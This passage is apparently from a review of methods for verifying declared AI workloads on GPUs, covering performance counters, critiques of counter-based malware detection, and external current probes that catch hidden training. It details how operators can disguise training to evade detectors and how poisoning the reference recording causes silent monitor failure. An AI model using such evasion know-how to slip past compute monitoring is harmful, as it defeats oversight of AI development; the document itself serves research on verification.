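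Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87 to 93 percent accurate. Neither they nor the repository's instructions break this range down by GPU, so accuracy on the H100, the only one of the three that a treaty would probably cover, may not be at the upper end. It is also unclear what the range measures, because Rahman and Tajdari describe Wave as separating families of inference workload, while the published tests concern claims about size.

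### The price of detailed counts

Rahman and Tajdari report an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent for Wave. At that overhead, a ten-second response would take between two and nine minutes. The repository contains timing results for all three GPUs, both with the full set of counters and with a single timing measurement, but its instructions include no percentages that would confirm the reported overhead.

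Rahman and Tajdari call this overhead prohibitive and point out that Nsight Compute is a debugging tool, never meant to run all day in a data centre. They are clearly right about continuous monitoring, but checking a company's claim about which model it serves doesn't require that. If the verifier profiled one request in a thousand, and all requests were alike, the extra computing time would be between 1.2 and 5.3 percent, which is tolerable. However, the verifier could draw conclusions about the other 999 requests only if it had some reason to think that the same model handled them.

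Detailed counts are hard to collect even when nobody is hiding anything. Chip makers want to know which kernels their customers run and how long each takes, to help them design better chips. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (McDougall, Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes gathering this data from deployed GPUs as a significant challenge for manufacturers.

### Comparing kernels with trusted recordings

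A verifier could record the counters during a trusted run of each kernel and compare later runs with that recording, instead of calculating the expected values. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this to protect GPU users from attackers who tamper with their programs.

ShadowScope adds a small marker routine before and after each kernel. The marker performs an operation rare in ordinary programs, so it stands out in the counts. While the program runs, a monitor repeatedly reads a group of four counters. For two of the four attacks in the study, these counted instructions executed, loads from memory, stores to memory and marker operations. The monitor cuts the resulting trace at the markers and compares each piece with the reference for that kernel. A piece matches if its correlation with the reference exceeds 0.8, and the monitor raises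 an alarm only after four mismatches in a row.

Almusaddar and colleagues collected 100 reference traces, 100 normal traces and 100 traces under attack for each program they tested. The rates in the table are averages across programs.

| Kind of tampering | GPU | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a program to the attacker's code | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping or disabling layers of a neural network | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
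| Corrupting stored data through repeated memory access | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

The second row comes closest to a verifier's problem, because the program no longer does all the work it should. In a normal run of CifarNet, a small image classifier, the trace shows eight separate kernels. Under attack, the second kernel is clearly missing. A verifier could hope to detect a missing step in a declared computation in the same way.

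Short kernels caused most of the problems because the counters can be read only at a limited rate, and some kernels finished before the monitor had taken 20 readings. The false-positive rate reached 25 percent for one sorting program. Running other work on the same GPU also made the traces less consistent. The average similarity between repeated recordings of AlexNet, another image classifier, fell from 0.98 when it ran alone to 0.90 when a different program ran beside it. Almusaddar and colleagues still regard 0.90 as strong similarity but expect the drop to cause more false alarms.

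They therefore also designed a hardware version, in which counters inside each of the GPU's processing blocks send their readings to a checking unit on the same chip. In simulation, it slowed programs by an average of 4.6 percent (ranging from 0.4 to 9.2 percent) and increased the chip's area by about 0.03 percent. The very large overhead of profiling is therefore probably due to the present tools rather than to detailed counting itself. But the simulated chip was modelled on the GTX 480, a graphics card from 2010, and nobody has built the design.

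ShadowScope is designed to protect a program from a remote attacker without special privileges, not to police the GPU's operator. Almusaddar and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot alter the counters or the data they produce, and that the program's owner cooperates by inserting the markers. NVIDIA's interface also restricts the monitor to kernels in its own software context, so it tracks the program under examination but not whatever else the GPU may be running. This design is reasonable for a customer who wants to protect a program, but an operator with something to hide has the opposite interests.

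A library of references also takes work to maintain. The study covered 18 programs, each with fixed kernels, but companies that serve language models keep rewriting their software for speed, and each change could require new recordings. Rahman and Tajdari mention a way to avoid this from Chen and colleagues, who used unsupervised learning, which needs no labelled examples, to analyse more than 30 machine-learning models on various kinds of hardware. Such a system learns what is usual and flags anything that differs. This saves effort but loses the main advantage of checking a declaration, because an anomaly contradicts no particular claim and an honest company's new software may look unusual too.

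### A counter designed for AI

Existing counters record general hardware events, and the verifier has to infer the neural network from them. *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters* (Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia, 2025) proposes SAMURAI, a design that adds an "AI performance counter" to the accelerator to record the network's activity directly. For each layer, the counter would record the number of arithmetic operations, the share of outputs that are zero, the average and extreme values, and how evenly the outputs are distributed. A small machine-learning model on the same chip would analyse these records as they arrive, so they would not need to leave the device.

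The experiments used SAMURAI to detect adversarial images, which someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Rahaman and colleagues generated altered images with one standard attack and tested three image classifiers on three collections of small pictures. The analysis models distinguished altered from unaltered images with 90 to 98 percent accuracy, and the best type of model averaged about 97 percent.

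The stated overhead of 3.9 to 20.7 percent is the analysis time as a share of the total running time, including the analysis. Overhead is usually measured against the original running time, which would make it about 4 to 26 percent. The counter does not exist in hardware yet. Rahaman and colleagues obtained its readings from software hooks, pieces of code that copy values out of a network as it runs, so they did not measure the accuracy or the overhead on a physical counter.

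The paper mentions preventing unauthorised use of AI chips, but its experiments don't address that problem, and its design assumes an owner who wants the protection. Its record of the operations in each layer would still be very useful for checking a declared model. Some of the proposed readings, however, depend on the values passing through the network as well as the amount of work. These readings help detect an altered image, but a company would have more reason to object to a verifier seeing them.

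### Reconstructing an inference process

The most ambitious attempt to learn about declared work from performance events began on CPUs. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* summarises a research sprint in which an AI governance group recorded memory events while language models ran on a CPU. For each page (a small, fixed-size block of memory), the group calculated features such as how many times the program had written to it. A small neural network could infer from these features what each part of memory held, such as weights, the model's outputs, or the intermediate results stored for earlier tokens. The method worked across a wide range of model designs, sizes and settings.

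The group wants to build monitoring tools that could show, for example, how much autonomous research an organisation has used its models for. Such a tool first has to find the relevant objects in memory without relying on the organisation's description of its software. Unlike ShadowScope and SAMURAI, this work is meant for overseeing the organisation that runs the model.

NVIDIA's built-in counters were too coarse to repeat the result on a GPU. They count how many times a processing block loaded data from main memory but don't record the addresses, so the group had to insert its own measuring code into the kernels. It also had to compress the results on the GPU, because exact records of 60 features for every page of an 80-gigabyte memory would have taken up about 10 gigabytes. After training on about 1,000 inference runs, the network classified 95 percent of pages correctly in new runs, compared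 with about 33 percent for always guessing the most common kind of object.

This is strong evidence of a signal, but it doesn't show that GPU counters are sufficient, since the successful version did not depend on them. The result rests on only two minutes of inference in total, and the group leaves to future work how to resist interference from the host computer, which the operator controls.

### A claim that can be refuted

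Classifiers that use management telemetry give a probability, and a company can always reply that its inference looks unusual. A specific declaration leaves less room for that reply. If the declared model must read 140 billion bytes of weights to generate a token and the counters show a tenth of that, either the declaration or the readings are wrong. Both sides can check the calculation, and the verifier doesn't need a secret classifier trained on examples the company has never seen.

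Searching for a forbidden model that fits the counts gives weaker evidence. If Wave's solver finds one, this shows that a violation is possible, but not that one took place, because the permitted model may fit equally well. If it finds none, the conclusion depends on the constraints' assumptions about how a model's layers can be arranged. Thirteen disguised cases with a single set of dimensions are little evidence that those assumptions hold against someone trying to break them.

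The company also has to accept some exposure. Wave's full title describes its oversight as "privacy-preserving", which is fair in that the verifier never handles weights or users' text. But the method works because the counts reveal the number and width of the model's layers, which some companies keep secret. The exposure probably stops there. According to a post on the specialist blog Computer Architecture Today, side channels have leaked the architecture of neural networks, but none can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters. The verifier could reduce the exposure further by having the solver report only whether the claim passed the check. Recomputation, in which someone reruns a recorded piece of the work, would test the same claim more directly, but it requires access to the model.

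Access to the counters is a harder problem. Many administrators restrict profiling counters for security reasons, so the verifier would need special permission on the operator's machines. The verifier would also have to rely on the operator's software to run the profiler and pass on the results. Both problems are smaller for a cloud company checking a tenant, so Wave currently seems better suited to that setting.

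Checking the declared model would make compute accounting more precise, though even a perfect check would leave the rest of the cluster's time unexplained, including any hours in which the cluster trained something else. Matrix multiplication takes about two operations per weight for every token, so a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion operations per token. If the verifier has confirmed the model's size and has a trustworthy count of the tokens served, it can estimate how much arithmetic the declared service required and ask the company about any large excess.

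## The case against, from counter-based detection on CPUs

Classifying a workload and checking a declared model both assume that a verifier can recognise what a program is doing from its counter readings. Security researchers have tested this assumption on CPUs for more than a decade, and the early results were encouraging. In *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection*, Demme, Maycock and colleagues (2013) reported that counters could identify malicious programs on Android and Linux machines. After examining a few variants of a malware family, their detector could recognise many other variants. Other researchers used counters to detect attacks that spy on a program through the cache.

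Sceptics have since re-examined this work and argue that many detectors did well only because the tests were easy. Some doubt that low-level counts can reveal a program's purpose at all. Their evidence comes from CPUs, so it doesn't establish how far these criticisms apply to accelerators.

### How a cache-attack detector works

Two programs that share a cache can push each other's data out of it, and the well-known timing attacks exploit this. These attacks cause unusual numbers of cache hits or misses, so a detector reads the cache counters at short intervals and checks whether the counts look like an attack.

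William Kosasih's survey, *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, sorts detectors by what they compare the counts with. A signature-based detector compares them with recordings of known attacks and raises an alarm if they are similar enough. It tends to be accurate on those attacks but miss new ones. An anomaly-based detector compares the counts with those of harmless programs and flags any that differ. It is more likely to catch new attacks, but it also raises false alarms when a harmless program changes its behaviour.

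Either kind can decide using a fixed threshold, such as a maximum number of cache misses per interval, or a machine-learning model. Thresholds can be good enough on a machine running few programs, but they do worse when many are running, so some researchers prefer learned models for realistic conditions.

All these designs depend on attacks disturbing the cache in a way that harmless programs do not. In 2015, Gruss and colleagues showed that not every cache attack causes the excess hits and misses that detectors looked for. Das, Werner and colleagues point out in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (2019) that Gruss and colleagues still recommended counters for detecting other cache attacks. The 2015 result is still damaging because detectors had relied on a sign that the known attacks happened to produce, and an attack could work without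 producing it.

### Forty-eight papers, two working programs

Kosasih examined the testing in 48 papers on detecting cache attacks with counters. Thirty-nine of the papers measured accuracy, and 32 of those reported false positives. He would accept only a false-positive rate of zero, because even rare errors add up when a detector checks every program all day. Few detectors of any kind would meet that standard.

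His other criteria are more reasonable. Thirty-one papers measured overhead, but only three made the detector and the benchmark program compete for the same processor core. Otherwise, the detector may run on an idle core and appear to add no overhead. Five papers called the overhead low without measuring it. Sixteen measured how quickly the detector detected an attack, while another 15 gave only the interval between counter readings, which can be much shorter than the time it takes to raise an alarm.

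The numbers on evasion matter most to a verifier. Twenty-two of the 48 papers acknowledged that an attacker might try to avoid detection, but only eight tested their detector against any modified attack. Most of the published accuracy figures therefore come from tests against attackers who made no effort to hide.

Kosasih also tried to run the detectors himself. He found code for two of them online and wrote to request the code for the other 46 papers. He received 21 replies, 13 of them with code, but only two detectors compiled and worked as intended, one by Payer and the other by Depoix and Altmeyer. He built a third using a neural network and techniques similar to those in the literature. Over eight hours, he tested each detector on 1,000 runs of harmless programs and 1,000 runs of two standard demonstration attacks. He measured overhead separately, as the slowdown in a file-compression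 benchmark.

| Result | Payer | Depoix and Altmeyer | Kosasih's own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 13.9% | 15.7% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Overhead, benchmark free to use another core | none | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Overhead, benchmark running on all cores | 0.5% | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| Overhead, benchmark and detector sharing one core | 1.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

The two published detectors missed about one attack in seven, although nobody had disguised the attacks. Both needed workarounds to do even this well. Payer's program developed memory errors after a few minutes, so Kosasih restarted it for every sample. Depoix and Altmeyer's program examined only processes already running when it started, so Kosasih had to launch each attack before starting the detector.

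The overhead figures depend heavily on the setup. Forcing a detector and a benchmark onto one core is close to a worst case, and a computer with spare cores would rarely slow down by 42 or 52 percent. The test on all cores is probably a better guide to a busy server. Even in that test, the overhead of Kosasih's own detector was five times its overhead in the easier test.

He also found that reading the counters more often can make detection less accurate. His detector made no errors when it read them every 100 milliseconds, but it missed 43 percent of attacks when it read them every 10 milliseconds. At one millisecond it missed 42.3 percent and wrongly flagged 2.8 percent of harmless runs. Attacks and ordinary programs both go through brief phases with very many or very few cache misses, and a short interval may capture only one such phase. He tested this on only one detector, so 100 milliseconds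 may not be the best interval for others.

The perfect score at 100 milliseconds didn't hold either when Kosasih tried attacks disguised as harmless activity. They stole data undetected by either published program and also evaded his own detector. He also cites Jiang and colleagues, who modified attacks on SGX, a protected area in Intel processors, and found that existing tools could catch them only with many false positives.

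### Errors in the counts themselves

A detector's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its counter readings, which Das and colleagues spent a year investigating. They focused on readings that vary between identical runs and readings contaminated by other programs.

In one experiment, they ran 21 very small programs, whose correct counts they could work out by hand, on three generations of Intel processors. Every program produced at least one extra event. The error was usually tiny. A loop that should have executed 2,000,007 instructions registered 2,000,252, an error of about a hundredth of a percent. But a program that did similar work with a single self-repeating instruction registered 253 instructions, where two other measuring tools found 1,000,007. It also registered 246 branches, although it contained none. Part of this disagreement may come from different conventions for what counts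 as an instruction, but a detector's designer who didn't know the convention would draw the wrong conclusion.

Counts become contaminated because the counters belong to the processor core, not to any one program, and an operating system switches a core between programs many times a second. To get a clean count for one program, the monitoring software has to save the counter values at each switch and restore them when the program resumes. Several well-known malware detectors did not do this. Das and colleagues observed 11,735 switches in one minute of running a single malware sample, enough to contaminate about 15 percent of the recorded data.

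Das and colleagues then measured how much a detector improved when the software handled the switches correctly. Its average score for telling malicious programs from harmless ones rose only from 87 to 89 percent. The gain was larger for identifying the malware family, where a decision tree improved by about 8 percentage points on average and by 32 for one family. Contamination therefore does the most harm where the categories are hard to tell apart. Even with clean counts, the detector confused harmless and malicious programs too often for practical use, and the researchers concluded that counters were too fragile to be the only source of evidence for the security tasks they studied.

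Frequent counter readings weakened detection here too. Das and colleagues tested a published detector for return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of a program's existing code. The detector caught the attack in 19 percent of its opportunities at the lowest reading frequency and in none at the highest. They attribute the decline to the readings, because each one interrupts the processor and adds to the counts.

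Security researchers had largely ignored such problems. Das and colleagues reviewed 41 security papers that used counters. All of them recommended counters, but only four acknowledged non-determinism, and none corrected for it. More than 45 percent of the papers they reviewed from performance analysis, high-performance computing and operating-system research, however, advised against counters, mainly because the values were inconsistent or the events differed between processors.

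These experiments concerned malware and code exploits, not cache attacks, and they used processors that are now old. Their importance also depends on how large a difference a detector must find. Das and colleagues warn that a variation of 1 to 5 percent can be enough to spoil a security model, but that variation would matter much less when detecting a program that doubles the activity of the whole chip.

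### Purpose leaves no count

Better counters would solve the problems that Das and colleagues describe, but not the one that Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) raise in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*. They ask why malicious purpose should show up in hardware events at all. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key, while a user might encrypt the same files to keep them private. The processor may do identical work in both cases. Whether the encryption is a crime depends on who holds the key, which counters do not record.

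A detector may still separate malicious from harmless programs in a test if the two groups differ in some other way. Zhou and colleagues accuse earlier researchers of inferring a cause from such correlations, often in small samples. Many had also recorded the counts in virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same programs in a virtual machine and directly on a real computer, every counter's readings differed between the two.

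In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs on physical machines, recording each program 32 times. The best of six models, a random forest, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.8 percent when recordings of the same programs could appear in both training and test data, and 81.3 percent when the test programs were new. A neural network's score fell much further, from 78.8 to 35.7 percent.

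Those figures come from one split of the data. Over 1,000 rounds of cross-validation, in which every program took a turn in the test set, the random forest averaged 83.8 percent on familiar programs and 83.6 percent on new ones. The neural network averaged 74.0 and 73.7 percent. New programs made the results more variable but hardly lowered the average. The test therefore supports Zhou and colleagues' complaint about earlier methods less than they suggest. It gives stronger evidence that the detectors were mediocre on both familiar and new programs.

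Zhou and colleagues estimate that such a detector would wrongly flag 264 of the 1,323 programs in a standard installation of Windows 7. They get this number by applying the share of alarms that are false, about 20 percent, to all the harmless programs, when they should have used the share of harmless programs that are flagged. The random forest's scores on new programs imply that this false-positive rate is about 15 percent, or roughly 190 programs, which is still too high for any company to install the detector.

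Zhou and colleagues also added ransomware to a common text editor and tested whether the models could detect it. Five of the six never identified the modified editor as malicious. They attribute this to the models' tolerance of noise, which the models need to classify ordinary programs.

The causal objection is weaker for some other tasks. Zhou and colleagues partly concede this, writing that counters may help detect low-level attacks on hardware. A cache attack has to interact with the cache, whatever its purpose, so there is at least a physical reason to look for it there. The same reasoning favours using counters to identify what kind of computation a chip is performing over using them to determine whether that computation is legitimate.

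### Cryptocurrency mining, a favourable case

Counters can detect a workload well when there is a strong physical reason for it to stand out, as there is with covert mining. A miner runs one algorithm over and over, and each algorithm makes its own demands on the processor. Some depend mainly on arithmetic and others on memory. Gangwal and colleagues built a detector around this repetition, and it separated mining from ordinary tasks almost perfectly.

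The detector still performed well when it used only the least informative 40 percent of its features. It also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs it had not seen, with at least 99.7 percent accuracy, because every Bitcoin miner has to run the same underlying algorithm. Malware programs, by contrast, may share a purpose without sharing any computation.

The tests were also easy in other ways. Gangwal and colleagues recorded each program individually and restarted the computer between samples. In the main experiment, recordings of the same 22 programs appeared in both the training and the test data, a practice Zhou and colleagues criticise. The test on unfamiliar miners avoided this overlap only for Bitcoin. Its harmless programs had all appeared in the training data, so it gives little evidence about false alarms on new ones.

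The detector also did not transfer between processor models. A profile from one laptop worked on another with the same processor, but not on one with a different model, even though both were Intel Core i7 chips. Gangwal and colleagues consider this manageable because manufacturers release a limited number of processors, and someone could profile each one. They expected the method to work on GPUs too but left that to future research.

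### The defenders' reply

Researchers who still use counters now favor more modest responses to an alarm. Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues respond directly to the criticisms by Zhou and Das in *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2022). They built a cache-attack detector into the Linux operating system, which handles the counters each time the processor switches programs. The detector flags a program as suspicious only after evidence against it has accumulated over an adjustable period.

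Carnà and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is fallible, so it restricts a suspect program's use of the processor or turns on security patches for that program alone, and never shuts it down. These patches can slow some workloads by as much as 30 percent, which is why some operators would rather not apply them to everything. A false alarm therefore slows a program but doesn't stop it. The researchers ran the system for a month, including for daily work, and reported no missed attacks, but this is evidence of reliability only if someone attacked their computers during that month.

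Another response is to do without counters. Cloud customers often have to, because Amazon, for example, disables the counters on shared machines for security reasons. *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* (Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs inside the program it protects. The detector repeatedly times access to the memory where the program keeps its secrets, and unexpected changes in the timing suggest that another customer is interfering.

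On the researchers' own machines, this detector caught at least 99.7 percent of each kind of attack, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.13 percent. In Amazon's cloud, the figures were 98.6 and 0.83 percent. During twelve hours without an attack, the false-positive rate was 0.02 percent. But the detector makes about 100 decisions a second, so this rate still means a false alarm about every 50 seconds. Daneshmand and colleagues can tolerate that because the first response is nearly harmless, and a slower, more accurate model soon cancels it if there is no attack.

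They also compared their system with two counter-based detectors, which they had to rebuild because the original code was not public. CacheShield reads the counters of the program it protects. It caught more than 99 percent of attacks when that program was busy but only 16 percent when it was idle and produced few cache misses to analyse. The other detector, by Cho and colleagues, watches every program on the machine. With nothing else running, it caught at least 99.8 percent of three kinds of attack and raised no false alarms. It caught 46 percent of attacks of the kind that Gruss and colleagues described in 2015.

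Ordinary software was an even bigger problem for the detector. Its false-positive rate was zero alongside a database and an encryption test, but 49 percent alongside a benchmark based on the Perl programming language and 68 percent alongside one based on a compiler. The compiler caused 25 times as many cache misses as one of the attacks. A rival team rebuilt and tested these detectors, so the originals might do somewhat better. Still, the results fit the sceptics' account that detectors are highly accurate on familiar attacks when little other software is running, and much less accurate when either the attack or the surrounding software changes.

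Daneshmand and colleagues also tested attacks that sacrificed speed to be less conspicuous. The detector that watches every program caught none of the altered versions of one standard attack. CacheShield kept working against stronger alterations, and the new system against stronger ones still. Even the mildest alteration made the attacks slower than the researchers consider practical, so the results are a stress test rather than a prediction about real attacks. The researchers attribute the ranking to what each detector observes, because slowing an attack weakens the traces of the attacker's own activity sooner than it weakens the effect on the victim. Watching the victim helps only against spying, since a hidden training run has no victim program for a verifier to watch.

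## The case for measuring current outside the chip

Nearly every detector so far depends on software that a suspected operator would control. Some researchers therefore want the verifier to own the sensor and attach it outside the chip, for example around a GPU's power cables. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could add such devices to existing chips and engineers could design them primarily for security. By contrast, fixing a flaw in the chips' own security features might require replacing millions of chips.

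An operator who cannot falsify the readings can still change the work that produces them. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well detection from a GPU's current works when an operator does this. Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier to recognise training from the current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector trained only on declared work. Each experiment used one H200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, hosted by the company Amodo Design, so together they cover at most two chips.

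### A coil around the power cable

The sensor in both experiments was a Rogowski coil, a loop of finely wound wire that closes around a cable without touching the metal inside. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too, which induces a small voltage in the coil. This voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so a circuit adds it up over time to recover the current's rise and fall. A digitiser then turns the signal into a series of numbers.

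Gargiulo and Kulp recorded about 10 million numbers a second, while the power sensor built into an NVIDIA GPU provides a new value only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025). *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 the built-in sensor measures during only 25 percent of the running time. In one test on an A100, the reported power for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts. These gaps matter much more for an event that lasts a few hundredths of a second than for the average power of a steady job, so they are compatible with the close agreement that Rahman and Tajdari found between a GPU's readings and a wall meter.

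The probe's very high speed was mostly unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to 38,000 readings a second, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 percent, because almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. A cheaper sensor might therefore be good enough. Van der Vlugt and colleagues designed one that takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than 100 euros in parts, although its purpose is to help programmers save energy.

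The probe also has drawbacks. It provides one signal instead of the nine in management telemetry. A Rogowski coil cannot measure a steady current, and the one used in these experiments responds only to variations faster than 34 cycles a second. It therefore records the pattern of the GPU's activity but not the total energy, which a verifier would want for compute accounting. It also misses the power that the GPU draws through its motherboard slot, which can be up to 75 watts. Somebody has to enter the data centre to install the probe and then make sure that it stays in place.

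### Recognising training by its current

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. They ran 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, in inference and in three kinds of training. They also recorded 25 other workloads, including sorting and an idle GPU. They recorded each case ten times, reloading the model each time so that the GPU's earlier activity would not affect the result.

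The classifier used the same two-stage arrangement of random forests as Rahman and Tajdari's, with 30 features of each recording as input. Most of these features describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and the rest describe its rhythm. None depends on the overall strength of the current. The classifier correctly sorted 97 percent of recordings into training, inference and other work, even though the models in the test were not in its training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been correct 55 percent of the time.

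They then recorded another 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise, again with all seventeen models. The table shows the share of these traces that the classifier recognised as training. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals for the average rate across models.

| Kind of training | Classifier trained only on ordinary work | Trained on the other disguises | Trained on all disguises, tested on new models |
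|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Hardest disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The middle column shows the held-out test. Three of the disguises hardly helped the operator once the classifier was trained on examples of other disguises. The fourth still escaped detection quite often. The last column suggests that this was because the disguise was new, since unfamiliar models caused little trouble.

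The added rule depends on the optimiser update, a step that inference lacks, in which the chip changes the weights at the end of each training cycle. In most of these experiments, a cycle processed eight texts of 512 tokens, or 4,096 tokens. The forward and backward passes take about six operations per weight for each token, or roughly 25,000 per weight in each cycle. The update takes perhaps a dozen, but the chip has to fetch every weight from memory, together with its gradient (the direction in which it should change) and often some running averages, and write the results back. The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for data, so the current drops. In the recording, the update appears as a short, deep dip, with most of its signal at low frequencies.

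The forests had trouble with the hardest disguise because they use features of the whole five-second recording, and the update took up only a tiny part of it. The rule searches for the dip directly. If it finds a deep enough dip of the right kind, it changes the forests' classification from inference to training.

Adding this rule raised detection to at least 98 percent, but that figure is less impressive than the other held-out results. Although the forests had no examples of the hardest disguise, Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch it. They also set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms in their own ordinary recordings, but it caused some in recordings they had set aside for testing. A new disguise might require another rule.

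The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report it. The smallest reduction came from a disguise that the classifier caught every time. The disguise that was hardest to detect reduced speed by 34 to 69 percent and restricted which weights the operator could change, which limits what a model can learn. An operator could therefore lose much of its training speed and still have the training detected.

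One weakness of the study is that its inference recordings show models only reading prompts, never generating text, which the serving cluster in the opening example would do all day. Kimpson later rebuilt the classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied it to his own. It never mistook text generation for training. But the version trained on disguises flagged all of his prompt reading as training, while the version trained only on ordinary work flagged 2 percent of it and completely missed one hidden training run. Kimpson's copies were somewhat less accurate than the originals, reaching 91 percent on the original data, and his equipment filtered the signal differently. Even so, a verifier could not have known in advance which of the two mistakes its classifier would make.

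### Learning only the declared work

A verifier can avoid some of these problems by checking for departures from permitted workloads instead of trying to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to use measurements of a chip's activity. In the default approach, the verifier runs permitted and forbidden work on its own chips, trains a classifier on the measurements and applies it to the operator's chips. In the alternative, which Kimpson calls a signature check, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's chips, record the permitted workloads there and later investigate whatever departs from those recordings.

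A verifier that checks a chip's activity against the signatures of declared workloads doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. To pass the check, training has to look like one of those workloads, whereas it can evade a classifier just by not looking like training. However, the check requires the operator to declare everything the chip will do.

Kimpson tested the idea with 23.4 hours of recordings in 62 runs. The declared work consisted of generating text, reading prompts and idling. The other runs contained ordinary training, training under five kinds of disguise, and programs unrelated to AI. The check has three parts:

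1. **The fit.** A program cuts the recordings of declared work into five-second windows, calculates 25 features for each, and gives them to an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees divides the windows at random points, again and again, until they are separated. An unusual window usually ends up alone after only a few divisions, so the forest gives it a high score. The forest sees no training of any kind.
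2. **The threshold.** The forest scores further recordings of declared work, made on a different day. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5 percent of these windows exceed.
3. **The alarm.** During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five in a row stay below it.

The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows under every disguise. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text-generation windows and 0.1 percent of idle windows. The detection rates are weaker evidence than these false-alarm rates because they come from recordings that Kimpson also used while developing the method, although the forest was not fitted to any of the training windows in those recordings.

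On that day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The recordings cut four episodes short, and the check detected the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, close to the minimum that the alarm rule allows. Kimpson counted 47 episodes as detected even though the alarm was already on when they began, probably because the previous episode had only just ended. Stricter and looser thresholds and alarm rules also detected all 188. However, every episode used the same kind of disguise. A classifier that had learned from labelled examples of training on the same GPU also detected all 188, so the signature check's main advantage is that it needs no such examples, not that it is more sensitive.

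An alarm also does not mean that the GPU is training. Undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI kept the alarm on 99.8 percent of the time, and a company's harmless but undeclared experiment would set it off too. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions but does not by itself prove a violation.

The margin was also thin. On the forest's scale, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, about 400 times fewer than the 70-billion-weight model in the serving example, and it ran on a single GPU. A company that serves many models to a changing number of users would have a much wider range of declared work, which could erase the margin. The disguises were fixed in advance, so Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adjusts to it. He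 also left out the disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp. His results are therefore good evidence that the check works under favourable conditions, but little evidence about whether it would catch a determined state.

### From one GPU to 10,000

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day. The verifier could not investigate each one, so here too it would have to ignore isolated alarms.

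Even this estimate is very uncertain. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one false alarm occurred while it was idle. The GPU generated text for less than half an hour, without a false alarm. With so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval), or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a day per GPU, Kimpson would need about three days of text generation with no false alarm. The test day included no prompt reading, so the false alarm rate for that is unknown.

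### Loud and silent failure

A signature check depends entirely on its recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. He deliberately spoiled the reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure.

A loud failure causes alarms during declared work. This can happen if the inspectors record text generation but forget that the GPU will sometimes be idle. When Kimpson included only text generation in the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the idle time. The monitor was useless in that state, but the verifier would notice the problem immediately and could record the missing workload.

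In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm during declared work. This can happen by accident. Kimpson fitted the forest only to text generation but set the threshold using both text generation and idling. Because the forest had not been fitted to idling, it gave idling very high scores, which pushed the threshold too high for training to exceed. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes, while raising no more alarms on declared work than a working monitor would.

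An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference, because training then counts as part of the declared work. In some of Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in the reference was enough to cause this failure.

The verifier can check for silent failures by running a positive control, a job it knows to be training. If the monitor does not respond, something is wrong. The monitor flagged every window of ordinary training with the sound reference but only 0.17 percent with the accidentally spoiled one, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. However, with some spoiled references the monitor still recognised ordinary training but missed disguised training. Kimpson concludes that a control must resemble the declared work about as closely as the hidden work it stands for does. The verifier therefore still needs examples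 of disguised training, if only to test the monitor, which removes part of the method's advantage.

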